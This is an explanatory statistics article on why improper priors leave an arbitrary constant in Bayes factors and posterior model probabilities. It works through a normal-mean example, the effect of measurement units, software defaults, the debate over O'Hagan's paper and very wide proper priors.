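# Improper priors in Bayesian hypothesis testing: the arbitrary constant in Bayes factors and posterior model probabilities

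## Improper priors, Bayes factors and posterior model probabilities

In Bayesian statistics, an improper prior is a non-negative weighting of the possible values of an unknown quantity, with infinite total mass. No rescaling can turn it into a probability distribution, which must have total mass one. Statisticians routinely use improper priors to estimate quantities they know little about in advance, and in most cases the answers are sensible. Hypothesis testing is harder because an arbitrary multiplying constant stays in the result.

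### Models, likelihoods and Bayes factors

A statistical model describes how data arise, usually with some unknown numbers called parameters. Suppose n = 25 independent measurements from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1 have an average of 0.5. The average of 25 such measurements has a standard deviation of 1/√25 = 0.2, so 0.5 is z = √n × 0.5 = 2.5 standard deviations from zero. A classical two-sided test of θ = 0 gives a p-value of about 0.012, which means that if θ were zero, an average at least this far from zero would occur in about one of every eighty such samples.

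We compare two models. In model 0, θ is exactly 0, and in model 1, θ may be any real number. Model 0 is a point null hypothesis, which is a model that fixes a parameter at one exact value. The two models are nested, meaning that the simpler one is the larger one with a parameter held fixed.

The likelihood, p(x | θ), is the probability density of the observed data x at a given value of θ. For one value of θ it is an ordinary density over the data that might have occurred. With the data held fixed and θ varying, it is a curve over θ, and the area under that curve need not be one. In the example the curve is

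p(x | θ) = K exp(−25(θ − 0.5)² / 2),

where K gathers all the factors that do not contain θ. The curve peaks at θ = 0.5, where it is e^3.125 ≈ 22.8 times as high as at θ = 0.

A Bayesian model also needs a prior, g(θ), which distributes weight over the parameter values before the data come in. Bayes's theorem combines the prior with the likelihood to give the posterior, the distribution of θ after the data:

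p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) g(θ) / m(x), where m(x) = ∫ p(x | θ) g(θ) dθ.

The denominator m(x) is the marginal likelihood, also called the evidence. It is the average of the likelihood over the parameter values, weighted by the prior. If the prior has total mass one, this average lies between the smallest and largest values of the likelihood (Llorente, Martino and colleagues, *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection*, 2022). Model 0 has no free parameter, so its marginal likelihood is p(x | 0).

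The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two marginal likelihoods:

B10 = m1(x) / m0(x).

A value above 1 means the data were more probable under model 1 than under model 0. Some authors use the inverse ratio, B01. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, put the null hypothesis in the denominator when comparing results with standard likelihood ratio tests, and add that weighing evidence against a null hypothesis is more familiar.

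To get from a Bayes factor to the probability of a model, one needs the probabilities of the models before the data. The ratio P(model 1) / P(model 0) is the prior odds, and the same ratio after the data is the posterior odds. Bayes's theorem links them:

posterior odds = B10 × prior odds.

Posterior odds of O in favour of model 1 correspond to a posterior probability of O / (1 + O) for model 1 and 1 / (1 + O) for model 0. These probabilities are relative to the two models compared, so they sum to one even if both models are wrong.

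The arithmetic is easier to see if model 1 is temporarily replaced with a cruder model in which θ can only be 0.5 or 1, each with prior probability one half. The likelihood at 0.5 is 22.8 times the likelihood at 0. The likelihood at 1 equals the likelihood at 0, since 0 and 1 are equally far from the observed average. The cruder model's marginal likelihood is the average of its likelihoods at 0.5 and 1, so B10 = (22.8 + 1) / 2 ≈ 11.9. With prior odds of 1, the posterior odds are also 11.9 and the cruder model has posterior probability 11.9 / 12.9 ≈ 0.92. If its prior probability were only 0.1, the prior odds would be 1/9 and the posterior odds 1.32, which is a probability of 0.57.

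Verbal labels for Bayes factors vary. In Kass and Raftery's condensed version of the scale proposed by the geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys, a Bayes factor between 10 and 100 is "strong" evidence against the null. On their own modified scale, "strong" covers values from 20 to 150, so 11.9 is only "positive". They present both scales as rough descriptions.

### What an improper prior is

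An improper prior has the form g(θ) = c × h(θ), where h is a non-negative function whose integral over all parameter values is infinite. A proper prior must integrate to one, which fixes its multiplier. No value of c makes an improper prior integrate to one, so c is an arbitrary constant that can be any positive number. The simplest example is the flat prior, with h(θ) = 1 on the whole real line.

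A flat prior gives the interval from 0 to 1 half the weight of the interval from 0 to 2, whatever the value of c, but it does not give either interval a probability. Jeffreys accepted this. In *Theory of Probability*, first published in 1939, he suggested that when a quantity can range over infinitely many values, it may be convenient to represent certainty by ∞ rather than 1, which keeps the ratios for finite ranges determinate. Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2008), in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, do not think this convention is correct. Under it, every event with an infinite range can receive the value ∞, which makes "θ is above 0" indistinguishable from "θ is above 1,000".

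### Why people use improper priors

People usually choose improper priors because they have little prior information. Every proper prior, however wide, puts nearly all of its probability in some bounded range, and someone who knows almost nothing about θ may have no basis for choosing that range. *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (Kass and Wasserman, 1996) mentions avoiding this choice as one reason to use improper priors. A flat prior also keeps the analysis simple, because the posterior is the likelihood rescaled to have area one.

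An older argument is Laplace's rule, later known as the principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probability to each of a finite number of possibilities unless there is a reason to do otherwise. Extended to a parameter that can be any real number, it gives the flat prior. A well-known weakness of the rule is that the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Kass and Wasserman repeat an example about the star Sirius. If the possibilities are "life" and "no life", then life has probability 1/2. If they are "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets", it has probability 1/3. Continuous parameters have the same problem, because a prior that is flat in θ is not flat in e^θ, so someone has to choose the scale on which to be indifferent.

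Invariance arguments are meant to make that choice less arbitrary. Suppose one laboratory records temperatures in degrees Celsius and another records the same temperatures in kelvins, which differ by a fixed shift. If the measurements are normal with known variance, both laboratories face the same formal problem and, the argument goes, should use the same prior. If this must hold for every possible shift, the prior must be flat. For a positive quantity such as a standard deviation σ, the relevant change is one of scale, as from inches to centimetres. *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data* shows that indifference to multiplication by any constant β requires p(βσ) = p(σ) / β, which p(σ) ∝ 1/σ satisfies. This prior is flat in the logarithm of σ, so it gives the range from 1 to 2 the same weight as the range from 10 to 20, and its mass is infinite both near zero and towards infinity.

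This reasoning has a gap. Since an improper prior is only fixed up to a constant, one could require only that the two laboratories' priors be proportional. Kass and Wasserman observe that this weaker requirement admits a much larger class of priors, which for shifts includes every function of the form e^(kθ). Invariance therefore leads to the flat prior only if the two priors are required to be equal.

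Jeffreys turned these ideas into working rules for estimation (for testing he recommended different priors). He used a constant prior for a parameter on a bounded interval or on the whole real line, and 1/σ for a parameter that must be positive. In 1946 he added a general rule that makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how much information the data are expected to provide about the parameter at each of its values. With several parameters, the rule uses the determinant of the information matrix. The rule gives equivalent priors on every scale, which removes the difficulty with θ and e^θ. In the running example the Fisher information is the same for every θ, so the general rule also gives the flat prior.

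The rules sometimes give different priors. When the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution are both unknown, the general rule gives 1/σ², while treating them separately gives 1/σ, which Jeffreys preferred. Kass and Wasserman argue that in his later writings he came to regard priors as conventions that scientists could settle by international agreement, like units of measurement. In *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"* (2009), a former student recalls that Jeffreys accepted a uniform distribution over the whole line if the posterior was sensible.

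### Why the constant cancels in estimation

Martino and Llorente (2026), in *A note on the area under the likelihood and the fake evidence*, separate Bayesian inference into two levels, estimating parameters within one model and comparing models. The arbitrary constant causes no problems in parameter estimation, as the running example shows.

Give θ the flat prior g(θ) = c in model 1. The marginal likelihood is the integral of prior times likelihood,

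m1(x) = ∫ c K exp(−25(θ − 0.5)² / 2) dθ = c K √(2π/25) ≈ 0.501 c K,

since the area under a bell curve of this shape, with variance 1/25 and height 1, is √(2π/25). Dividing prior times likelihood by this quantity gives the posterior:

p(θ | x) = c K exp(−25(θ − 0.5)² / 2) / (c K √(2π/25)) = √(25/2π) exp(−25(θ − 0.5)² / 2).

The constant c appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, as does K. The posterior distribution of θ is normal with mean 0.5 and variance 1/25, whether c is 1 or 1,000. Under this posterior, θ lies between 0.11 and 0.89 with probability 0.95 and is positive with probability 0.994.

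The interval from 0.11 to 0.89 is also the classical 95% confidence interval, so intervals computed this way from repeated samples would cover the true mean 95% of the time. Some statisticians count this agreement in favour of the flat prior. The result also doesn't depend on the prior's range being infinite. A proper prior that is uniform between −10 and 10 gives practically the same posterior, because the nearer end of that range is more than 47 posterior standard deviations from 0.5. Martino and Llorente show that the posterior approaches the rescaled likelihood as the range grows.

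The cancellation depends on one condition, that the integral of likelihood times prior be finite:

∫ p(x | θ) h(θ) dθ < ∞.

If the integral of the likelihood times the prior is finite, the posterior is proper even though the prior is not. According to *The Bayesian Way* (2025), improper priors typically give proper posteriors in regular models, but there are exceptions, some of which look harmless. For a coin with unknown probability p of heads and the improper prior 1/(p(1 − p)), one head and one tail are enough to make the posterior proper. If every toss lands heads, however, the integral diverges near p = 1 and there is no posterior distribution.

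Kass and Wasserman describe a model for grouped measurements in which the group means vary with standard deviation τ, and the analyst uses the seemingly natural prior 1/τ. The likelihood tends to a positive value as τ approaches zero, while the prior has infinite mass near zero, so the integral of their product is infinite however many measurements there are. Kass and Wasserman warn that the computer output does not always reveal the problem.

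Even when the integral is finite, the posterior can give poor estimates. With separate flat priors on many normal means, each measured once with variance 1, the posterior mean for the sum of their squares exceeds the standard unbiased estimate by twice the number of means. With 100 means the excess is 200. Such problems grow with the number of parameters. The running example has only one parameter, and its likelihood has a finite area after a single observation, so the flat prior is safe for estimating θ.

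## Why the arbitrary constant stays in the Bayes factor

The constant cancels in estimation because the numerator and denominator of the posterior of θ come from the same model and contain the same constant. The numerator of a Bayes factor comes from model 1 and its denominator from model 0. Each has its own constant, and the two need not be equal, so they may not cancel.

### The derivation

Let model 0 have parameters θ0 with the improper prior c0 h0(θ0), and let model 1 have parameters θ1 with the improper prior c1 h1(θ1). The constants do not depend on the parameters, so they come out of the integrals:

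m0(x) = c0 ∫ p0(x | θ0) h0(θ0) dθ0

m1(x) = c1 ∫ p1(x | θ1) h1(θ1) dθ1

Dividing the second line by the first gives

B10 = (c1 / c0) × ∫ p1(x | θ1) h1(θ1) dθ1 / ∫ p0(x | θ0) h0(θ0) dθ0.

The data enter only through the two integrals. O'Hagan (1995), in *Fractional Bayes Factors for Model Comparison*, derives the result this way and concludes that the Bayes factor depends on the ratio of two unspecified constants. Berger and Pericchi (2001), in *Objective Bayesian Methods for Model Selection*, reach the same result by considering the analyst's choice of priors. An analyst who proposes h0 and h1 could just as well have proposed c0 h0 and c1 h1, which would multiply B10 by c1/c0.

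The data can't determine c1/c0. Suppose two analysts use the same h1 with different values of c1. They disagree only about the probability of model 1. They get the same posterior for θ1, and from it the same predictions for future observations under model 1, so no observation could show that one of them has the better c1.

If only one of the priors is improper, only one constant is arbitrary. In the running example, model 0 has no free parameter, so B10 is proportional to the c in model 1's prior. With several parameters, the constants can partly cancel. *Bounds on Intrinsic Bayes Factors and Least Favorable Intrinsic Priors* (2026) has an example in which both models contain an unknown mean and the test concerns a precision (the inverse of a variance). The constant for the shared mean cancels, and the one for the precision remains. O'Hagan's form of the general result is thirty years old,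 and the result is still standard. *Stochastic Bayes factors* (2026) gives it as a reason why Bayes factors cannot be used with improper priors.

Jeffreys also saw the difficulty, but he treated it as a problem of normalisation. A flat prior has infinite total mass, so dividing by that mass makes the density zero everywhere, and the Bayes factor then favours the null hypothesis infinitely strongly whatever the data. Robert and colleagues correct this in their commentary on Jeffreys, explaining that the Bayes factor is undefined rather than always infinite. Dividing by infinity amounts to setting c = 0, which is another arbitrary choice.

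### The running example

For the 25 observations with mean 0.5, the marginal likelihood of model 1 under the flat prior c is c K √(2π/25), as in the estimation problem. Model 0 puts θ at 0, where the likelihood is K exp(−25 × 0.5² / 2) = K exp(−z²/2). The factor K cancels, since both models use the same likelihood function, and

B10 = c √(2π/n) exp(z²/2) = c × 0.501 × 22.8 ≈ 11.4 c.

With prior odds of 1, the posterior probability of model 1 is 11.4c / (1 + 11.4c). The table gives this probability at four values of c for this data set and for two others of the same size, with sample means of 0 and 0.8.

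| c | B10 for z = 2.5 | P(model 1), z = 2.5 | P(model 1), z = 0 | P(model 1), z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.114 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 1.14 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 11.4 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.9993 |
| 10 | 114 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.9999 |

For the actual data, z = 2.5, the choice of c can give model 1 nearly any posterior probability. The two models are equally probable at c = 0.088, while c = 1.67 gives model 1 probability 0.95 and c = 0.0046 gives it 0.05. The posterior for θ within model 1 is the same in every case. When z = 4, the Bayes factor favours model 1 for all four values of c in the table, though it would still favour model 0 at c = 0.0001.

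In the column for z = 0, the sample mean is exactly zero, which is the strongest support that 25 observations could give to model 0. Yet with c = 10, model 1 still has posterior probability 0.83. This happens because B10 is smallest at z = 0, where it equals c √(2π/n). For n = 25, this minimum is above 1 whenever c is greater than about 2, so no data set of that size can favour model 0.

Robert, Marin and Rousseau (2010), in *Bayesian Inference*, work through the case of a single observation with c = 1. The probability of the null hypothesis then cannot exceed 0.285. It is 0.055 when the observation is 1.96 and 0.014 when it is 2.58. These values are close to the classical p-values of 0.05 and 0.01, but only because n = 1 and c = 1. With 25 observations and z = 1.96, the same c gives the null a probability of 0.23. Robert, Marin and Rousseau conclude that their formula has "no validity whatsoever",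 because the choice of constants completely determines the answer.

### Why c = 1 is not neutral

A prior density has units, so setting c = 1 does not remove the arbitrariness, even though h(θ) = 1 is the simplest way to write a flat prior. If θ is a length, a density of 1 per centimetre is the same as a density of 100 per metre, so the prior specified by c = 1 depends on the unit.

Suppose the 25 observations are lengths in metres, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. With c = 1 per metre, B10 is 11.4. Now a colleague enters the same data in centimetres. The standard deviation is 100, the sample mean is 50, and z is still 2.5, because it has no units. For measurements with standard deviation σ the formula becomes

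B10 = c σ √(2π/n) exp(z²/2),

so the colleague who also writes h(θ) = 1 gets B10 = 1,141 and a probability of 0.999 for model 1. In kilometres, B10 is 0.0114 and the probability is 0.011. The three analysts have the same lengths, the same null hypothesis and the same prior "density of 1". If they convert the constant along with the data (1 per metre is 0.01 per centimetre), they all get 11.4 again, but then they have to agree on the unit in which c was 1 to begin with.

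Measuring θ in standard deviations of a single observation removes the dependence on whether lengths are in metres or centimetres. The running example already uses this unit, since the variance is 1. But this doesn't explain why the standard deviation of one observation should be the unit. We could equally measure θ in standard errors of the sample mean, which are 0.2 here. A density of 1 per standard error is 5 per standard deviation, so B10 becomes 57 and the probability of model 1 becomes 0.98.

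The constant is arbitrary even for improper priors that have no units, such as 1/σ, the usual prior for a standard deviation. Many people write the same prior as 1/v, where v = σ² is the variance. The two forms give the same relative weights, but dv/v = 2 dσ/σ, so setting the constant to 1 in the second form instead of the first doubles the marginal likelihood.

We can also judge c = 1 by the proper prior it resembles. A uniform prior on an interval of length L has density 1/L. If the interval covers nearly all of the likelihood, this prior gives almost the same Bayes factor as a flat prior with c = 1/L. So c = 0.01 acts like a range of 100 units, and c = 1 acts like a range of one unit, for instance from 0 to 1. That is a rather confident prior, and its range happens to be centred on the sample mean. Berger and Pericchi call the Bayes factor at c = 1 "a reasonable value". That may be true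 in comparison with the value from an arbitrary, very wide proper prior, but it is on the high side for these data. Among all normal priors centred on zero, the one most favourable to model 1 gives B10 = 5.5, less than half the 11.4 obtained with c = 1.

Subject knowledge might supply the constant, at least roughly. According to *Holes in Bayesian Statistics* (2020), understanding the units in real physics problems should be enough to set a reasonable prior to within an order of magnitude. In the running example, an order of magnitude is the difference between a posterior probability of 0.53 and one of 0.92. The article adds that smaller factors can accumulate when a model has many parameters. A factor of two in each of ten parameters multiplies to 1,024.

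### What software does with a flat prior

Computing a marginal likelihood numerically requires a value for c, and leaving c out amounts to setting it to 1. Stata, a widely used statistics package, uses 1. Documentation on the website of the reseller TStat defines the flat prior as "a prior with the density of 1", so that the logarithm of the posterior, before normalisation, equals the log likelihood. This density is per unit of the parameter, so it depends on the units in the data file. For a regression coefficient, those include the units of the explanatory variable, so converting that column from kilograms to grams changes the constant. Stata's own quick-start examples for regression use flat priors for the coefficients.

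The Stata manual page for *bayesstats ic*, the command that reports Bayes factors, warns that they are "not applicable to models with improper priors". Under methods and formulas, however, the same page allows comparisons of such models as long as the resulting marginal densities are proper. Taken literally, this exception covers nothing, because an improper prior always gives an improper marginal density. For each θ the likelihood integrates to one over all possible data sets, so the total mass of m(x) equals that of the prior, which is infinite. If the condition means only that m(x) must be finite for the observed data, the running example meets it, and the user still gets B10 = 11.4 in one unit and 1,141 in another.

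Missing constants also cause trouble with proper priors, but there they can be estimated. *hdbayes* (2025) describes an R package for analysing new data with the help of historical data. Many of its priors are not normalised, which does not affect sampling from the posterior but can make Bayes factors wrong. Simulating draws from the prior gives an estimate of the missing constant. This is impossible for a flat prior on the whole line, which has no normalising constant and cannot be sampled.

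### Whether more data cure the problem

In estimation, a large sample makes almost any smooth prior irrelevant. It is natural to expect the same of model comparison, and the discussion of O'Hagan's paper at the Royal Statistical Society in 1994 turned partly on this point. The running example gives the terms of the dispute. Taking logarithms of the formula for B10,

2 ln B10 = z² − ln n + ln 2π + 2 ln c.

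The constant adds a fixed amount, 2 ln c, to a total that otherwise changes with the sample. If model 1 is true, z² grows in proportion to n. If model 0 is true, z² stays around 1 on average and the −ln n term slowly lowers the total. In either case, 2 ln c eventually becomes too small to matter. More generally, O'Hagan shows that for nested models under standard conditions, the posterior probability of the true model tends to 1 if the ratio of constants is specified in advance.

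It matters that c is fixed in advance. An analyst who measures θ in standard errors and sets c = 1 per standard error is in effect using c = √n, which cancels the −ln n term. The Bayes factor is then at least √(2π) ≈ 2.5 at every sample size, so it never favors model 0, even when model 0 is true.

In the discussion, A. P. Dawid argued that the prior adds a bounded term to a log Bayes factor that grows like n in one case and falls like −ln n in the other, so for extensive data "this is not worth worrying about". For small data sets, he argued, prior opinion is relevant and should be elicited carefully. David Draper was also surprised that O'Hagan worried about a bounded term.

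O'Hagan accepted the mathematics but replied that "O(1) can be big", where O(1) denotes a quantity that stays bounded as n grows. Real samples are finite, and people rarely collect enough data to make the choice between models conclusive. The numbers from the running example mostly support O'Hagan. Multiplying c by 100, as the change from metres to centimetres did, adds 2 ln 100 = 9.2 to the total. To offset it, z² would have to change by 9.2, the difference between z = 2.5 and z = 3.9, or between a p-value of 0.012 and one below 0.0001. Murray Aitkin, another discussant, similarly noted that the bounded term may be substantial compared with ln n. At n = 25, ln n is only 3.2, and it does not reach 9.2 until n = 10,000.

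How many more observations would make up for a factor of 100 depends on which model is true:

- If model 1 is true and the sample mean stays at 0.5, about 41 more observations are enough, for a total of 66.
- If the true mean is 0.1, an analyst who already has 1,000 observations needs about 1,000 more.
- If model 0 is true, B10 falls only in proportion to 1/√n, so the sample has to be 10,000 times larger. In place of 25 observations one would need 250,000.

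Dawid's argument is therefore good when there is a large effect. It is much weaker when the null hypothesis is true, and people who test a null hypothesis usually want to allow for that possibility.

O'Hagan also argued that extra data do less to remove sensitivity to the prior than to move it from the parameters to the comparison of models. He wrote that it is almost as if there were a "law of conservation of sensitivity". Within one model, the posterior depends only on the relative heights of the prior over the range that the likelihood supports. As more data shrink that range, a smooth prior becomes nearly constant across it and drops out of the posterior. The marginal likelihood depends on the absolute height of the prior over the same range, which does not drop out.

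A normal prior for θ with variance 1 and mean t is proper, so it shows the effect without an arbitrary constant. With one observation and a sample mean of 0.5, moving t from 0 to 2 raises the posterior mean of θ by 1 and reduces the Bayes factor to 61% of its value at t = 0. With 25 observations and the same sample mean, the posterior mean rises by only 0.08, but the Bayes factor falls to 38%. More data make the estimate less sensitive to t and the comparison more sensitive. However large the sample, though, the Bayes factor never falls below about 37% of its value at t = 0, so in this example the "law" describes a transfer only up to a limit, as Dawid's bounded term also implies.

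An example in Stata's manual shows how large the effect can be in an ordinary data set, the fuel efficiencies of 74 cars, which average 21.3 miles per gallon. One model has a uniform prior for the mean between 10 and 30, and another has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 30. The posterior means are 21.3 and 21.0, with standard deviations of about 0.65, so the estimates hardly differ. But the Bayes factor is e^7.08, or nearly 1,200, in favour of the uniform prior. Near 21.3, the uniform prior has a density of 0.05 and the normal prior about 0.00004, and the ratio of these densities accounts for almost all of the Bayes factor.

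James Berger and Julia Mortera did not regard this sensitivity as a defect. They held that it is inherent in Bayes factors and that only a departure from Bayesian reasoning can reduce it. They recalled a client who found a new statistical answer unstable because it came with a standard error, and preferred the old best guess, which had none. This is a fair defence of sensitivity to a prior that somebody believes, but it does not apply to c in an improper prior, because c does not represent anyone's opinion about θ. Dawid advised eliciting prior opinion for small samples, but a client may have little opinion to elicit. O'Hagan, replying to another discussant, said that a proper prior forced out of such a client is hard to trust.

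Dawid also suggested spreading a single improper weighting over the parameter spaces of all the models together. The posterior probabilities of the models will then usually be well defined, even though the prior probabilities are not. Dawid conceded that this still requires a ratio of constants, but thought that seeing where the ratio comes from might help in choosing it. O'Hagan replied that specifying such a weighting is equivalent to specifying c1/c0, and that Dawid was therefore "merely evading the original problem". Both accepted that someone has to choose the ratio.

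### When the constant does no harm

The constant cancels from a Bayes factor if both marginal likelihoods contain the same one. Martino and Llorente describe a common case in which the models differ only in a tuning parameter η, such as the noise level, and share the unknown θ and its improper prior c h(θ). The Bayes factor between two values of η is then a ratio of two integrals, each multiplied by the same c. Martino and Llorente call the integral without c a "fake evidence" because it is not the probability density of the data under any model, but it can still be used to rank the models.

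The running example becomes such a family if the standard deviation σ of the observations is unknown and θ has the flat prior c under every σ. Write SS for the sum of squared deviations of the observations from their mean. Integrating the likelihood over θ gives

m(x | σ) = c (2πσ²)^(−n/2) √(2πσ²/n) exp(−SS / (2σ²)).

Suppose SS is 24, so the sample variance is 1. The Bayes factor for σ = 1 against σ = 2 is then 2^24 × e^(−9) ≈ 2,070, regardless of c or the unit of length.

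If σ is also allowed to vary continuously, m(x | σ) is largest at σ² = SS/(n − 1), the usual unbiased estimate of the variance. Maximising the likelihood over θ and σ together gives SS/n, which is too small on average. For the two observations −1 and 1, these estimates are 2 and 1. Martino and Llorente count the unbiased estimate as an advantage of integrating θ out. They also test the approach on a harder regression problem with 200 data points and two unknown tuning parameters in the curve. Over 2,000 simulated data sets, the values that maximise the area under the likelihood had a mean squared error of 0.032.

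Martino and Llorente conclude that the common statement "improper priors are not allowed for model selection" is technically wrong. This is true, but the exception is less surprising than it sounds, because a continuous family of models indexed by η is a single larger model with parameters θ and η, and choosing η is estimation. They go on to put a second improper prior on η and compute its posterior, in which both constants cancel, as they would in any posterior.

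The cancellation also requires θ to mean the same thing in every member of the family. Consider the regression y = θαx + noise, with α as the tuning parameter. Every positive α gives the same set of possible lines, since θ can make up for any change in α, so no data can be evidence for one α over another. Yet with the same flat prior on θ for every α, the area under the likelihood is proportional to 1/α. The Bayes factor for α = 1 against α = 100 is therefore 100, even though the arbitrary constant has cancelled. As in the metres-and-centimetres example, changing α changes the unit of θ. In Martino and Llorente's regression formula, the corresponding term depends on the determinant of a matrix built from the curve's components. They interpret this term as a penalty on complexity, but part of it comes from how the user scaled the components.

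The exception mostly does not cover comparisons of models with different numbers of parameters. For nested models, Martino and Llorente allow an improper prior only for a parameter that all the models share. In the running example, model 0 lacks θ, so c does not cancel. Treating model 0 as the member θ = 0 of a continuous family does not help, because a single point then has posterior probability zero. O'Hagan thought that a sharp null hypothesis should rarely count as a separate model with its own probability. For anyone who agrees, the running example reduces to estimating θ, where the flat prior is safe. Anyone who does want a probability for θ = 0 has to find a value for c.

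## Replacing the improper prior with a very wide proper one

One way to avoid choosing c is to use a vague proper prior, such as a normal with mean zero and a huge variance K, which has no arbitrary constant. Once K is large enough, increasing it further barely changes the estimate of θ, but it still changes the Bayes factor. Analysts who use such priors often expect K to stop mattering for both.

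### The Bayes factor under a wide normal prior

In the running example the data enter the comparison only through their average x̄, because the scatter of the observations around x̄ has the same density under both models and cancels. Under model 0, x̄ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/n. Under model 1, x̄ is the sum of θ, which has variance K, and an independent error with variance 1/n, so x̄ is normal with mean 0 and variance K + 1/n. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two densities at the observed x̄:

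B10 = √[(1/n) / (K + 1/n)] × exp(n x̄²/2 − x̄² / (2(K + 1/n))).

Substituting x̄² = z²/n gives

B10 = (1 + nK)^(−1/2) × exp((z²/2) × nK/(1 + nK)).

The exponential never exceeds exp(z²/2), which is 22.8 for these data, while the factor in front of it shrinks towards zero as K grows. The table shows the result for four values of K, with prior odds of 1. The last column gives the z at which B10 would equal 1 with 25 observations.

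| K | Prior standard deviation | Posterior mean of θ (standard deviation) | B10 | P(model 0) | z needed for B10 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.481 (0.196) | 3.96 | 0.20 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.500 (0.200) | 0.45 | 0.69 | 2.80 |
| 10⁴ | 100 | 0.500 (0.200) | 0.046 | 0.96 | 3.53 |
| 10⁶ | 1,000 | 0.500 (0.200) | 0.0046 | 0.995 | 4.13 |

The posterior for θ hardly changes from K = 100 onwards. But over the whole table, the null hypothesis goes from unlikely to almost certain on the same 25 observations. B10 keeps falling, by a factor of about ten for every hundredfold increase in K.

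Strong data can still overcome a wide prior. *The Bayesian Way* attributes the conflict to the order of limits. For a fixed K, B10 grows without bound as the sample mean moves away from zero, and for fixed data it falls to zero as K grows. The last column shows that the sample mean needed to favour model 1 rises slowly as the prior widens. Even with a prior standard deviation of 1,000, a sample mean above 0.83 would favour model 1.

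Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox*, proves that whenever |z| is above 1, the Bayes factor crosses 1 at exactly one value of nK. For z = 2.5 this "flip point" is nK = 510.7, so K = 20.4 in the running example, a prior standard deviation of 4.5. Narrower priors favour model 1 and wider ones favour model 0. Support for model 1 is strongest at nK = z² − 1, where K = 0.21 and B10 = 5.5.

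Lovric calls this a paradox within Bayesian inference, because two analysts can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. In the leading example, with 50 observations and z = 2, B10 is 1.21 if the prior standard deviation is 0.8 and 0.68 if it is 1.5. These values are on opposite sides of 1, but both are weak evidence, since the probabilities of model 1 are 0.55 and 0.40. Another of Lovric's examples is more worrying. With 5,000 observations and z = 1.96, B10 falls from 1.6 to 0.048 as the prior standard deviation rises from 0.05 to 2, and 0.048 is fairly strong evidence for the null.

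### The implied constant

As the previous section noted, a wide uniform prior acts like a flat prior whose c is the uniform density. The same holds for any smooth proper prior g that is much wider than the likelihood. Over the short range where the likelihood is appreciable, g hardly changes, so its value at the estimate θ̂ = 0.5 can come out of the integral:

m1(x) = ∫ p(x | θ) g(θ) dθ ≈ g(θ̂) ∫ p(x | θ) dθ.

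Dividing by the marginal likelihood of model 0 gives

B10 ≈ g(θ̂) × √(2π/n) exp(z²/2).

This is the flat-prior formula with g(θ̂) in place of c. Every wide proper prior therefore gives roughly the same Bayes factor as a flat prior with c set to the proper prior's density near the estimate, which is its implied constant. For the N(0, K) prior with large K, the implied constant is 1/√(2πK). At K = 100 it is 0.040, and multiplying it by 11.4 gives 0.45, as in the table. The approximation is good even at K = 1, where the density at 0.5 is 0.352 and the product is 4.02, compared with an exact value of 3.96.

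An analyst who picks K = 10⁴ has therefore picked c = 0.004. The Bayes factor now depends on the width instead of the constant, and it is as arbitrary as before if the analyst had no reason for choosing that width.

*The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (Cousins, 2014) derives the same approximation for particle physics. If τ is the width of the prior and s is the standard error of the estimate, the Bayes factor for the alternative is proportional to (s/τ) exp(z²/2). Physicists and statisticians often call s/τ the Ockham factor, because it penalises a model that leaves its parameter very uncertain. At z = 4 the maximised likelihood ratio favours the alternative by about 3,000 to 1, so an Ockham factor below 0.00034 reverses the preference. Cousins finds cases in particle physics where this happens. At z = 5, the field's usual standard for announcing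 a discovery, the factor would have to be below 0.0000037 to reverse the preference.

Michael Lavine and Robert Wolpert gave an example in the discussion of O'Hagan's paper. A single observation x = 5 comes from a normal distribution with variance 1. Model 0 sets the mean θ to 0, and model 1 has a uniform prior for θ between −m and m. For every m of at least 10, the posterior for θ is practically normal with mean 5 and variance 1. But the marginal likelihood of model 1 is about 1/(2m), so it can be anywhere from 0.05 to nearly 0, depending on m.

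The null density in their printed example is wrong. They give 6 × 10⁻¹², but the standard normal density at 5 is exp(−12.5)/√(2π), or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. They probably left out the factor ½ in the exponent, which would give 5.5 × 10⁻¹². With the correct density, B10 is about 336,000/m:

| m | B10 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 34,000 |
| 1,000 | 340 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 |
| 336,000 | 1 |
| 10²⁰ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

At m = 10 the evidence against the null is 34,000 to 1, not the ten billion to 1 that Lavine and Wolpert's figure implies, but this does not affect their argument. People use an improper prior hoping that its posterior will be close to the one any carefully chosen proper prior would give. Lavine and Wolpert point out that many proper priors give nearly this posterior but completely different Bayes factors, so there is no single Bayes factor for the improper prior to approximate. They conclude that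 the investigator has to specify the alternative hypothesis in more detail. O'Hagan accepts the example but concludes instead that if a client cannot say whether a moderate or a huge range better describes what they know, the Bayes factor will not be robust, whichever range the statistician chooses.

### Whether a very wide prior ought to lose

One response is that the Bayes factor correctly follows from the prior, but the prior is wrong. Under a normal prior with variance 10⁶, the probability that θ is more than 100 units from zero is 0.92, and the probability that it is within one unit is 0.0008. A scientist who believed this would expect a sample mean in the hundreds, so a sample mean of 0.5 would be a good reason for them to prefer θ = 0.

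Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, argues that as the prior under model 1 becomes more diffuse, the only definite information left is that θ might equal the special value, and this outweighs anything in the data. Robert sees a "deep coherence" in choosing the null in this limit, since someone with no idea about θ under the alternative has no basis for choosing the alternative.

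This defends the arithmetic but removes the reason for using the wide prior. People choose K = 10⁶ because they know little about θ, and few of them believe that θ is probably in the hundreds. Bowater (2025), in *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference*, describes spreading a prior more thinly over the real line as a standard but questionable way to weaken prior information. Bowater's alternative is to specify the prior over only part of the range of θ and to treat the rest as partly or completely unknown.

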